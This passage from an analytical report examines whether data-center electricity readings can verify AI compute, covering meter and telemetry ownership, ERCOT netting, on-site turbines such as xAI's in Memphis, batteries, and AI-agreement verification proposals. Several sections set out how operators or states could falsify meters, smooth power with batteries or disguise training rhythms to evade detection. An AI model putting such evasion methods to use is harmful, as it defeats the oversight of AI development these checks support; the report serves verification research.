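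A utility that wants to check a data center can therefore concentrate on protecting the far-end readings of the lines that feed it. If the operator can't change any of those, no false load reading has the form a = Hc, and a large enough false reading leaves a detectable residual. The utility's staff would also see the two ends of the same line disagree by 10 MW, and a short line loses too little power to explain that. They know which end the operator can access, so they wouldn't need an algorithm to decide which to investigate.

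### What regulators ask of large loads

Since 2025, regulators have asked for more information about data centers' load, mainly because sudden changes in it can threaten the grid's reliability. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the US and Canadian grids. NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026) describes disturbances that planning studies had not predicted, in which large amounts of load disappeared. NERC had responded in September 2025 with an alert recommending practices for connecting large loads. The replies showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers and other computing loads.

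On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it did so because customers' cuts to large loads and significant load oscillations were happening within seconds, which left control rooms little or no time to react.

The May alert sets out seven "Essential Actions", addressed to utilities, grid planners and grid operators rather than to data centers. Recipients had to report on their progress by August 3, but NERC can't penalize them for not carrying out the actions. Several would help someone who wanted to check a data center's load:

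- Action 4 covers the tests when a data center is connected. The utility should check that each telemetry point works and, after the site is energized, that all parties have consistent telemetry data. Where possible, it should test the site at full load and at no load with the computers installed.
- Action 6 asks utilities to install fault recorders, which record continuously at low resolution and in more detail during a disturbance. A utility may instead get access to recorders that the data center's owner already has.
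- Action 7 asks grid operators and utilities to set up direct communication with data centers, so that they can send them instructions.

The full-load test could be the most useful to an overseer, because the comparison of load changes described earlier could then use a change as large as the site's whole load. The comparison wouldn't catch anything the operator changed afterwards unless the utility repeated the test. NERC suggests repeating some commissioning steps after a significant change to the site. None of the seven actions includes comparing telemetry with the revenue meter, though a utility that ran the test would have both sets of figures.

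As with other telemetry, data from a recorder that the operator owns isn't grid-side data, even if the utility can download it. NERC leaves the sampling rate, triggers and retention period to be chosen for each site.

Action 1 of the alert calls for planners to collect a site's expected highest and lowest load, how quickly that load can change, its on-site generation, and the purpose of its computers, such as AI training or cryptocurrency mining. The data center would supply this information, and the alert doesn't require a measurement to confirm the stated purpose.

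NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) also proposes regulating large computing loads directly, through a new category of registered company subject to its reliability standards. The draft criteria in the May alert cover loads of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kV and have more than 1 MW of computing equipment, which would include the 200 MW example site. If NERC adopts the proposal and then writes telemetry standards for this category, an operator could face mandatory requirements for the first time. The requirements would concern reliability, and if they made the operator responsible for supplying its own data, they would do little for an overseer who distrusted the operator.

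Texas has a separate process under Senate Bill 6, which directs the state's utility commission to set standards for connecting large loads in ERCOT's region. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, from the body that oversees NERC's standards in Texas, says the rules will cover net metering, load forecasts, cuts in large loads' demand and a review of transmission costs, with implementation planned throughout 2026. The rules could affect many sites. In June 2026, ERCOT was tracking about 438 GW of proposed large loads, about 89% of them data centers, though many will probably never be built.

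The table compares the sources of load data for a 200 MW site that takes power at 138 kV and generates none of its own. It assumes Houston's ownership rules and the accuracy that ERCOT requires of polled meters. The telemetry accuracy is an estimate based on the 2 MW instrument error used above.

| Source | Owner | Who could alter it | Accuracy | Time resolution | Independence from the operator |
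|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meter | Utility | Utility staff, or someone who gets past the seals or passwords | About 0.5%, at worst 0.8% | 15 minutes | Fairly high, but the equipment is on the operator's land |
| Check meter on the same transformers | Utility | The same people | The same | 15 minutes | The same, but it shares any false signal from the transformers |
| Check meter with its own transformers | Utility | The same people, who would have to alter two circuits | The same | 15 minutes | Higher if it is in the utility's substation |
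| Telemetry from the operator's substation | Utility owns the telemetry unit, and the operator supplies the sensors and wiring | Utility staff, or the operator through the sensors and wiring | About 1%, possibly worse | Seconds | Low to moderate |
| Telemetry from the far ends of the lines | Utility | Utility staff, or an intruder in its substations or network | About 1%, possibly worse | Seconds | High |
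| Operator's report or submeters | Operator | Operator | Unknown unless someone else tests it | Whatever the operator chooses | None |

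## Which load figures still depend on the operator's word?

Even if the revenue meter is correct, an observer must rely on the operator to learn much of what happens inside a data center. The meter records only the net flow across the delivery point, so it can't show how much power the site generates for itself or how much of the total reaches the computers. Governments have begun asking operators for these figures, but so far they mostly accept the answers without checking them.

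A simple sum shows what is missing:

site load = metered power + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

The utility measures only the first term. Anyone who wants the others has to ask the operator or find another record.

### Generation behind the meter

Suppose a data center uses 300 MW and generates 100 MW of that with gas turbines on its own land. Its revenue meter shows 200 MW, the same as the example site's. Over 30 days the meter records 144,000 MWh while the site uses 216,000 MWh. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the substation balance, the far-end telemetry and the state estimate all match the meter because they cover only the power on the utility's lines, and the turbines' 100 MW does not flow over those lines.

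The reading is still useful as a minimum. Unless a battery is charging, a site that draws 200 MW is using at least 200 MW. But a reading of 200 MW doesn't rule out a load of 300 MW or 500 MW.

Even a site without a permanent power plant can move its load off the meter by switching to backup generators. *Information Is Power*, a 2026 report by Maksimov that argues for mandatory disclosure, describes voltage fluctuations in Virginia that made 60 data centers disconnect from the grid and switch to their generators. Grid operators in Texas and the eastern US have seen load fall by about 1,500 MW in such events, though the computers presumably kept running.

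A meter on the generator would settle the question if someone other than the operator controlled it. But in Texas, a 100 MW plant that feeds only the data center beside it delivers nothing to ERCOT's system and might not connect directly to its transmission grid, so ERCOT might not poll its meter. The US Energy Information Administration runs ten surveys of companies that produce, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). These may include some on-site plants, but the companies fill in the forms themselves.

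Fuel is harder to hide. A turbine that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 286 MW of gas to make 100 MW, or about 23 million cubic feet a day. A gas supplier normally meters a flow of that size for its own bills. Gas use gives only a rough estimate of output, because the same gas would make 86 MW at 30% efficiency and 114 MW at 40%, but either figure would put the site's use far above 200 MW. Diesel would be even more conspicuous, because making 100 MW would take roughly 600,000 liters a day, or about 20 tanker trucks.

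Large turbines normally need an air-quality permit too. The permit limits how many turbines may run, and therefore how much the site can generate. It may also require the operator to monitor emissions. The operator usually keeps those records, although a regulator can ask for them.

Thermal images from an aircraft or satellite can show which turbines are running when the image is taken. At 35% efficiency, 65% of the fuel's energy becomes heat, about 186 MW in this case, and most of it leaves through the exhaust stacks. An image would be hard to convert into megawatts, though, and the operator could start the turbines an hour later.

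### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began running a data center in Memphis before its main grid connection was ready. The start was in June 2024, according to SELC's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a press release from an environmental law group that opposes the site's turbines. That August, the county health department said that the turbines had no air permit. Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that xAI had built a gas main to feed them.

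The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that supplies Memphis's utility, approved the site's large power request only that November (LPM, 2024). By May 1, 2025, xAI had connected to a new substation. Until then, the turbines had powered the GPUs of the project's first phase, according to Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

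The *2025 xAI Update* (2025) from MLGW, the city's utility, lists 142 MW from the new substation and 8 MW from an older one nearby. It doesn't give the load before the new substation opened. If that load was also 8 MW, the utility's records showed the load of a modest factory while xAI ran a supercomputer on gas.

The number of turbines is less certain. SELC gives 35, and *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) gives "as many as 35". County permits can't confirm either figure, because none of the turbines had one before July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that officials cited an exemption letting the turbines run without a permit for up to 364 days. An SELC lawyer replied that no such exemption exists for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. Either way, the emissions record was missing for the months when the site depended most on its own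 power.

On July 2, 2025, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. *Wiki/Primary documents*, a third-party wiki page that quotes the permit, lists the holder as CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate, so a search of the county's permits for xAI's name could miss it. The permit allows up to 247 MW through 2027, according to Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site*. That is about 16.5 MW per turbine. The permit also requires reports twice a year and five years of monitoring records.

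With those turbines available, the load could have been anywhere from 150 MW to about 397 MW when MLGW's meters read 150 MW. The upper limit is uncertain because SELC said at the time that xAI was still using turbines the permit didn't cover.

In Memphis, MLGW sells both gas and electricity. It had signed four electric service agreements with xAI, a gas service agreement, and another to carry gas through its pipeline (MLGW, 2024). It therefore probably held enough data for an overseer to estimate how much electricity the turbines were generating. At a site with separate gas and electricity suppliers, an overseer would have to get records from both.

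### Netting in Texas

Netting means subtracting the smaller of load and generation from the larger before settlement. ERCOT does this for each 15-minute interval. If load is larger, the difference settles as load and carries the charges that customers share. If generation is larger, the difference settles as generation. A 300 MW data center that shares a connection with a 1,000 MW power plant would appear in settlement as a 700 MW power plant, and the data center wouldn't appear.

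Netting also saves money, because the 300 MW site with 100 MW of its own generation pays shared charges on only 200 MW. ERCOT's protocols don't include a reason for restricting netting, but the conditions suggest the concern is who pays for the wires. Without the restrictions, a company could subtract the output of a wind farm in West Texas from the load of its data center in Houston, even though the power crossed hundreds of miles of lines that other customers help pay for.

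ERCOT allows netting in three main layouts:

- The load and generator share a single connection point.
- They connect at the same substation and voltage, through common equipment such as circuit breakers.
- They connect to a common switchyard, with connection points no more than 400 yards apart. The generator must be large enough to serve all of the plant's load, and the links to the connection points can't be assets whose cost the utility recovers from its customers.

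Two older arrangements also qualify. They cover some plants that sell power to the customer that uses their heat, and private networks that already existed in October 2000.

Whether an observer can see a site's load and generation separately depends on its layout. In a common switchyard with several connection points, the load and the generator have separate meters and ERCOT subtracts one reading from the other, so the original readings still show both. With a single connection point, the settlement meter may record only the net. The 300 MW site couldn't net in a common switchyard because its 100 MW plant is too small to serve its load, but it could net at a single connection point, where its generation is harder to see.

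ERCOT keeps a simplified diagram of the meters and telemetry points in each common switchyard that has several connection points. An overseer would want this diagram, but it wouldn't prove that the arrangement is lawful. ERCOT states that it has no duty to verify lawfulness and that approving a metering design doesn't verify it.

### Batteries

A battery mostly changes when power crosses the meter and has little effect on the total. Suppose a training run makes a site's load swing between 150 MW and 250 MW. A battery that charges at the low points and discharges at the high ones can hold the flow at the delivery point near 200 MW. The billing record averages out such swings even without a battery, but the battery would also hide them from grid-side telemetry, which might otherwise have shown them.

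This removes one of the few clues to the kind of computing a site is doing. Maksimov writes that training load can spike or drop in under a second as the system alternates between training and saving its progress. Inference, running a finished model for users, draws less power and is steadier, though it rises at busy times of day. A flat load of 200 MW doesn't rule out that the site is training a model.

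A battery can hide very little electricity use over a month. xAI's Memphis site has 150 MW of batteries. If they can run at full power for four hours, they hold 600 MWh, about 0.4% of what a 200 MW site uses in a month. To hide 100 MW for the whole month, an operator would have to start with 72,000 MWh stored, 120 times as much. Batteries also lose energy, and the meter counts the loss as consumption. At 85% efficiency, discharging 600 MWh once a day loses about 106 MWh, an average of 4.4 MW.

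Batteries matter more for short events. xAI's agreement with TVA and MLGW requires it to cut its grid use when demand is high, and the Memphis Chamber listed such events among the batteries' purposes. xAI can presumably comply by discharging the batteries without slowing any computers, so a dip in metered load at those times is weak evidence that computing fell.

Texas has detailed rules for one case in which a battery owner supplies figures for settlement. A battery that trades in ERCOT's market buys the energy it stores on wholesale terms, but those terms don't cover the power for its own cooling and controls, called auxiliary load. Where separate metering isn't feasible, ERCOT allows the owner to report auxiliary load from its own sensors, so the owner influences how much of the battery's power gets the wholesale terms.

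Suppose 25 MWh flows into the battery in one interval and 0.5 MWh of it is auxiliary load. If the owner reports only 0.25 MWh, ERCOT treats 24.75 MWh as charging energy instead of 24.5 MWh. The utility's meter measures all 25 MWh whatever the owner reports, so the owner's figure only affects how that total is divided between charging energy and auxiliary load.

An owner who cheated would want to understate the auxiliary load. The company officer's yearly attestation and the independent engineer's audit are meant to prevent this. The engineer must also consider whether the sensors have become less accurate with age. An owner who can't produce both documents must submit a design with separate metering within 30 days or lose the wholesale terms. ERCOT may also run its own audit.

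These rules are stricter than those for transformer loss data, for which a manufacturer's test report is often enough. But the audit may miss deliberate falsification, because the engineer can rely on laboratory tests of the same sensor model instead of comparing the owner's figures with measurements from other devices over the past year. Laboratory tests could reveal a poor design, but not that someone had altered the sensors at the site. The owner also has to submit the audit, so it presumably chooses and pays the engineer.

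The rules cover batteries in ERCOT's market, so a data center that keeps batteries only for its own use doesn't have to produce an attestation or an audit under them.

### Several tenants, or several supplies

When a data center houses many companies, the landlord is usually the metered customer, and the utility bills it for the total. If a 200 MW building has four tenants, the meter reading is the same whether each uses 50 MW or one uses 170 MW and the others 10 MW each. An observer can conclude that no tenant uses more than 200 MW (if the building has no generation of its own), but can't tell which tenant is running a large training job. If one tenant leaves as another expands, the reading may not change.

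The landlord of a shared data center probably has a submeter for each tenant so that it can pass on the cost of electricity. These readings may be better evidence than those from a single company's submeters, because the landlord gains from a high reading and the tenant from a low one, so they would have to cooperate to falsify the readings.

A single site can also have several supplies, so an observer may add up too few meters. In Memphis, the Chamber attributed the whole 150 MW to the new substation, but according to MLGW's figures, 8 MW of it was at the older one. Someone who read only the new substation's meter would have missed about 5% of the grid supply. By mid-2025, MLGW also expected a third substation to add another 150 MW, subject to TVA's approval.

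Some of xAI's power supply may cross a state line. xAI has another large building in Memphis, very near the Mississippi border. The wiki page also records approval of a permit for 41 permanent turbines for MZX Tech LLC. The civil rights group NAACP sued both MZX Tech and xAI in federal court in Mississippi in April 2026. Tennessee's records alone would probably give an incomplete picture of xAI's power supply.

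ERCOT's netting rules largely close this gap for the sites they cover. A netted load may connect to the transmission grid only through the polled meters in the netting arrangement. The one exception is a separately metered supply that serves up to 500 kW of auxiliary load during emergencies and maintenance, which would be 0.25% of the example site's load. For ordinary customers, the observer has to ask the utility for every account and connection at the address.

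### Computing and cooling

Even an observer who knows a site's full load doesn't know how much of it goes to IT equipment, which includes servers and networking. Maksimov puts that share at 60% to 95% of a data center's demand, or 120 MW to 190 MW for the example site. The rest goes to uses such as cooling, power conversion and lighting.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of the split between IT and other loads, is the facility's total power divided by the power of its IT equipment. Most data centers track PUE, but they calculate it from their own submeters.

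An operator could therefore understate its computing without touching the revenue meter. If the example 200 MW site has a true PUE of 1.1, its IT equipment uses about 182 MW. Reporting a PUE of 1.5 would make that appear to be 133 MW, hiding nearly 50 MW of computing. Hiding about that much at the revenue meter would mean making it read 150 MW instead of 200 MW. Misstating the PUE takes only a false number in a report, and the utility has no measurement to check it against.

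An inspector could test the operator's claimed PUE, because a PUE of 1.5 implies 67 MW of cooling and other overhead, while a PUE of 1.1 implies only 18 MW. The chillers, pumps and fans needed for 67 MW would be hard to miss. An outside observer could make a weaker check by comparing the load in different weather. If it rises by 10 MW between cool nights and hot afternoons while the computers do steady work, the increase is probably cooling. But this reveals only the part of the cooling load that varies with temperature, and the observer still relies on the operator's word that the work is steady.

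Maksimov points out that even a correct PUE measures the efficiency of cooling and power delivery but not how well the IT equipment uses the power it receives. Idle servers still draw power, and all of it counts as IT load. Other metrics are meant to cover this, but few companies have adopted them, and they don't yet account for newer AI chips.

Companies' voluntary disclosures are even less detailed. Most of the largest operators report a single electricity total for the whole company, which for Amazon could include its warehouses and grocery stores. According to a 2024 review of 13 major AI data center operators, cited by Maksimov, only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' use separately from the rest of the company's.

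### Surveys and disclosure rules

National totals for data center electricity come from models rather than meters. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), for example, bases its estimates on equipment shipments, typical use per device and simulations of cooling systems. A Harvard-led team instead multiplied the capacity of 403 large sites by the hours in a year and an estimate of the share of that capacity in use, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*.

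The Vanguard USA's *Study* puts the sites' electricity use at about 82 TWh a year, with a range of 68 to 99 TWh. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW and would have used about 141 TWh at full power, so the range corresponds to running at 48% to 70% of capacity. For a 200 MW site, that would be 97 to 141 MW. The estimate leaves out power plants built on site.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is trying to replace such estimates with answers from operators. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It planned to ask each of the 196 companies it identified there about at least one data center. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that the pilots would ask about behind-the-meter generation, PUE and cooling, and that it planned a mandatory survey afterward.

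On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment. In its notice, the EIA estimates 1,400 responses a year and 12,200 hours of work, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). That is about 8.7 hours per response, which is probably enough time to copy figures from a building management system but not to test the sensors that produced them.

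The notice doesn't specify whether answering would be mandatory, so it is unclear whether a company that refused would face a penalty. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, so nobody outside the agency could separate a false answer about one site from the national total. Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

At the governor's direction, ERCOT sent data center developers a survey of more than 250 questions on subjects such as energy, water and tax breaks. The survey asked more questions and got a better response than Texas's earlier attempts to collect water data. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on December 3 that 95% of the projects had answered. But the state will publish an individual project's answers only with the developer's permission, and six of the more than 400 projects had said they were open to that. ERCOT will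 not name the projects that refuse. For sites that already draw power, ERCOT could compare the answers with its settlement data, though KEDT doesn't mention any plan to do so.

The EU made disclosure mandatory in 2024, as devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* notes. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT equipment to report their energy use and efficiency figures, including PUE, to a European database. The operators supply the data, and each member state sets its own penalties.

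*Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, found no binding U.S. energy standards specifically for private data centers. A House bill, H.R. 9183, would require AI sites above 50 MW to submit yearly environmental reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. The threshold is based on a site's peak load or rated capacity, so on-site generation wouldn't necessarily bring a site below it.

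According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill would let the EPA fine an operator whose report was more than six months late, but it doesn't set an amount. The penalty described doesn't cover a false report sent on time, and the article mentions no check that would find one.

Other new rules would collect data from utilities, which have less reason to understate a customer's load. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of US legal news, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. It also reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 directing EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey that utilities fill in.

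But a utility can report only what it measures. It would report 200 MW for the 300 MW site that generates 100 MW itself, unless the form also covered on-site plants. If the register's threshold applies to power drawn from the grid, a 100 MW data center that generated 60 MW itself would draw 40 MW and would not have to appear on the register.

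## Who would have to cooperate in a falsification, and would it be worth it?

An operator could falsify its own revenue meter without outside help, but it would need people inside the utility to make the utility's other measurements agree with the false reading. Probably only a state could make every record agree. The saving on the electricity bill would be small compared with what the operator stood to lose. Hiding computing from an oversight scheme is a stronger motive, but an operator has easier ways to do that than tampering with a meter.

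### Three adversaries

The records an adversary can alter depend mostly on whose staff it controls. The table applies this to the 200 MW example site.

| Adversary | Records it could alter | Evidence it could not easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| Operator acting alone | The signals to the revenue meter, if it gets past the seal; telemetry from sensors it supplied; its submeters; its own reports | The utility's files and passwords; readings from the far ends of the lines; the gas supplier's bills |
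| Operator with help from utility or contractor staff | All of those, plus whatever the helpers handle: meter settings, seal records, test reports or the multiplier | Records that other departments keep; the grid operator's telemetry and state estimates; change histories |
| State that controls the data center and the utility | Every record kept inside the country | Satellite images; foreign records of chip and fuel sales; neighbors' readings on cross-border lines; defectors |

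Even an operator acting alone needs several of its own employees to take part. An electrician has to get into the metering cabinet, and anyone who compares the submeters with the bill will find that the building uses more than the utility charges for. The far-end readings would also reveal a missing 20 MW, which is about ten times the 2 MW error assumed earlier for a telemetry instrument. But ERCOT doesn't compare those readings with the billing record for a site like this, and the operator has to hope the utility doesn't either.

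An operator with help from inside the utility does not have to defeat a seal. A meter technician can fit a new seal and record its number, or sign a report for a test that never took place. A clerk can change the multiplier without visiting the site. Investigators have alleged insider help in several of the known cases, from Puerto Rico to Omsk. But each insider can alter only the records they work with, and in a large utility the control room and the billing department probably have different staff. In the earlier example, hiding 20 MW from state estimation meant changing seven readings at three substations. One bribed clerk is enough to falsify the bill, but the operator would have to recruit people in several departments to make all the records agree.

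A contractor's best opportunity to falsify the metering comes before the site opens, because an error present from the first day causes no sudden drop in recorded electricity use. The main protection is a commissioning test by someone the contractor doesn't work for.

A state could order the utility and the grid operator to keep consistent false records. It may not need to falsify any meter readings, because it could register the data center as an aluminum smelter, which also draws a steady load day and night. Checks of seals, meters and energy balances would then find nothing wrong, and an overseer would have to visit the address or look at aerial or satellite images.

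National statistics would not help detect a falsified meter either. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point to economists who used energy consumption to question China's reported growth. That check works on a whole economy, but a data center hiding 20 MW would account for only about 0.002% of the roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity China uses each year.

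### Who loses money when a reading is wrong

Utilities design their safeguards to catch readings that are too low, because those cost them money. But in most of Texas, the utility that owns the meter charges only for the use of its wires, and ERCOT spreads the cost of missing energy among the retailers. The company best placed to find a false reading therefore bears only part of the loss. A utility that also generates and sells the power has more reason to look for false readings, at least until it can pass the cost on to other customers.

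A reading that is too high brings the utility extra revenue, so normally only the operator has a reason to complain. The operator might not complain if a future agreement capped each site's electricity use at a percentage of its past use. An operator that overstated its load by 20 MW in the reference year would pay for electricity it didn't use but get a larger allowance. Schemes that pay customers to cut their demand have the same weakness, because a customer with an inflated baseline seems to have cut more. If one state owns both the operator and the utility, the higher bill is just a transfer between two of its companies.

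An energy balance at the substation would then show a surplus instead of a shortfall. A 20 MW surplus would be hard to explain, but a theft team looking for missing energy might not investigate it.

Shifting recorded usage from one interval to another is even harder to notice. If someone takes 5 MWh out of one quarter hour and adds it to the next, the day's total is unchanged and still agrees with the meter's running total. If the price is $1,000 per MWh in the first interval and $50 in the second, a customer paying real-time prices would save $4,750. Texas has also traditionally based large customers' transmission charges on their load in four quarter hours a year, one in each month from June to September. Lowering four of the year's 35,040 readings could therefore reduce the charge for the whole year.

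But an operator can lawfully get the same saving by slowing its computers or discharging batteries in those intervals, so tampering would be an odd choice. For an overseer, the main danger is a false timeline. A few altered intervals could make a jump in load appear to come before or after the date an operator says it started a training run. If anyone had kept telemetry for the same hours, it would show the discrepancy.

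### What hiding 20 MW for a year is worth

Under-reporting by 20 MW for a year hides 175,200 MWh. US industrial customers have recently paid an average of about 8 cents per kWh, according to the Energy Information Administration, which makes the hidden energy worth about $14 million. A customer this large would probably pay less, and at the $50 per MWh used so far, the energy is worth $8.8 million.

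The computers cost far more than that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data center with 5,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips needs about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. At that rate, the 200 MW site could power about 167,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at approximately $500,000, so the site's chips would cost about $5.2 billion, or about $3.6 million a day over four years. The H100's successors cost more, but they also draw more power.

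If the utility found the tampering and disconnected the site, two and a half idle days would cancel a year's savings of $8.8 million. Himadri Steel lost its supply the day after an inspection, though it later won its case. An operator that lost its grid connection might wait years for another, given the 438 GW of proposed large loads that ERCOT was tracking in June. A site with its own turbines could keep some of its computers running, so it would lose less.

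The criminal penalties are heavier for people than for companies. In Texas, avoiding payment for a public utility service by deception is theft of service under section 31.04 of the Penal Code. Once the value reaches $300,000, it is a first-degree felony, punishable by five years to life in prison. Hiding 20 MW of electricity use would reach that amount in less than two weeks. Section 28.03, on criminal mischief, also helps prosecutors show who did it. It presumes that whoever benefits from power that a meter failed to register correctly knowingly tampered with the supply, although a jury doesn't have to accept the presumption.

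A Texas court can fine a company up to double what it gained from a felony. Suppose the operator gains an amount G, and if the utility catches it, it repays G and pays a fine of 2G. With a probability p of detection, the operator comes out ahead on average if:

(1 − p) × G > p × 2G

This holds whenever p is below one third. India's Electricity Act of 2003 is stricter. For thefts above 10 kW, section 135 sets a fine of at least three times the gain on a first conviction, which lowers the break-even value of p to one quarter. A repeat offender faces a fine of at least six times the gain and a ban on receiving electricity for between three months and two years. If nobody compares the billing record with another measurement, the chance of detection could well be below one quarter. The fines alone then wouldn't deter an operator that cared only about the bill, though the threat of disconnection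 and prison probably would.

Rewarding informants would raise the chance of detection. Wasil and colleagues describe the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. On the same terms, an employee who reported the example site could receive between $1.8 million and $5.3 million from the maximum fine. An operator that paid several people to stay silent would have to compete with that reward.

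For an operator that wants to hide computing, the saving on the bill is irrelevant. The hidden 20 MW would power about 16,700 H100s. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and training commonly reaches around half of that, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the hidden chips would together do 10²⁴ operations in about 33 hours. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations.

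Even the revenue meter's ordinary uncertainty of about 0.9 MW could hide the power use of 750 H100s, which could do 10²⁴ operations in a month, so an operator would not need to tamper with the meter to exceed a limit that low. The problem grows with time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year, while the accuracy of revenue meters stays much the same.

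### How AI verification proposals use electricity data

Proposals for international AI agreements use electricity data either to find undeclared data centers or to check what declared ones are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden sites, and four include devices that measure chips from the outside, which can include measuring their power draw.

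Wasil and colleagues gave an early version of the argument for finding sites. They suggest that a government could get another country's grid data through espionage, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. They argue that an analyst who knows the total energy reaching a data center reasonably accurately can estimate how many operations it performed. They warn that this may reveal only large violations, and that a violator could evade it by masking the energy use or putting the data center inside a power plant. They don't discuss whether the grid data itself could be false. Espionage provides some protection against false data, because a state may keep accurate records for its own engineers, but stealing billing records doesn't help if those records were falsified.

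In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose using information about a country's power infrastructure to find data centers missing from its declarations. They expect that the country might object, because a map of its grid is strategically valuable. They therefore suggest a secure computation that compares the country's data with the other side's intelligence and reveals only the result. They acknowledge that this could still leak information in both directions. For example, if the overseer asks whether there is an unlisted 50 MW load in a particular valley, the country learns that someone suspects that valley.

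The more serious objection is that a hidden site can be small. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could split a prohibited training run among many sites of 5,000 chips. Each would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little for power data to be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only down to about 10 MW. They conclude that as violations require less computing, finding hidden capacity is the first part of an agreement to fail. Both papers recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a load of about 19 kW that no substation balance would detect.

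For declared sites, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which an overseer checks that the declared work explains nearly all the computing a site could have done. In one version, electricity meters on the servers' power distribution units show how many hours the chips were active. The declared work accounts for:

declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak performance that the work achieves. A declared run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s at 50% utilization takes about 556,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 700,000, about 144,000 are unexplained, enough for another 2.6 × 10²³ operations. But an honest operator that reached only 40% would have needed 694,000 chip-hours for the same run. Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, so the utilization estimate matters at least as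 much as the meter reading. They propose assuming an efficiency that is achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it.

They also consider false readings directly, which few of the other proposals do. Inspectors might have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the measured power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. The meters would go in tamper-evident packaging. Like nuclear inspectors, the overseer's staff could read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, so no data has to leave over a network.

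#### Can power show what the chips are doing?

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power draw alone can classify another state's workloads, since a state could imitate the pattern of permitted work. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code while the site runs its usual approved workloads. The inspectors would record the power draw and other signals, and later readings would have to match those records. Inspectors would have to repeat this after every major change, and they might not be sure that the code they saw was the code that ran.

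Power data is better at showing that a site is switched off. Scher and Thiergart rate this check as highly feasible within a year, using the site's power draw, knowledge of its on-site generation and perhaps thermal images. A 1 MW error matters little when checking whether a 200 MW site is running at all.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that no published study gave the false-positive rate of power-based training detection. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have since produced one from simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Training alternates between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and their method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it detects at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples. The most effective disguise they found, which varies the amount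 of work in each cycle, escapes detection in up to 73% of samples, but the method still catches at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day.

Disguising the rhythm also makes training less efficient. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If that held at large scale, a 20 MW run would need 39 to 73 MW to finish in the same time, and the larger total load would be harder to hide.

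The results come from simulated power traces in which the training run makes up 90% of the AI load. A 20 MW run inside a 200 MW site would produce a much fainter signal. The model also mostly assumes that the power reaches the meter unchanged, but a battery could smooth it, as described earlier. To smooth swings of 50 MW either way once a second, the battery would have to supply or absorb only about 7 kWh in each half-second, so it would be limited by its response speed rather than its storage capacity.

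Existing records couldn't support the method in any case, because it needs at least two readings a second from a meter that averages over no more than half a second. Even ERCOT's four-second telemetry is eight times too slow, so an overseer would have to install a new meter.

#### Hiding computing from an honest meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much work an operator could hide even if nobody can falsify the meter. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and even the values the chip multiplies, and the operator controls all of these. An overseer who doesn't know the energy cost of the declared work has to allow for the most expensive honest version. The operator can run the cheapest version and spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of the machine's capacity, the hidden work can be up to:

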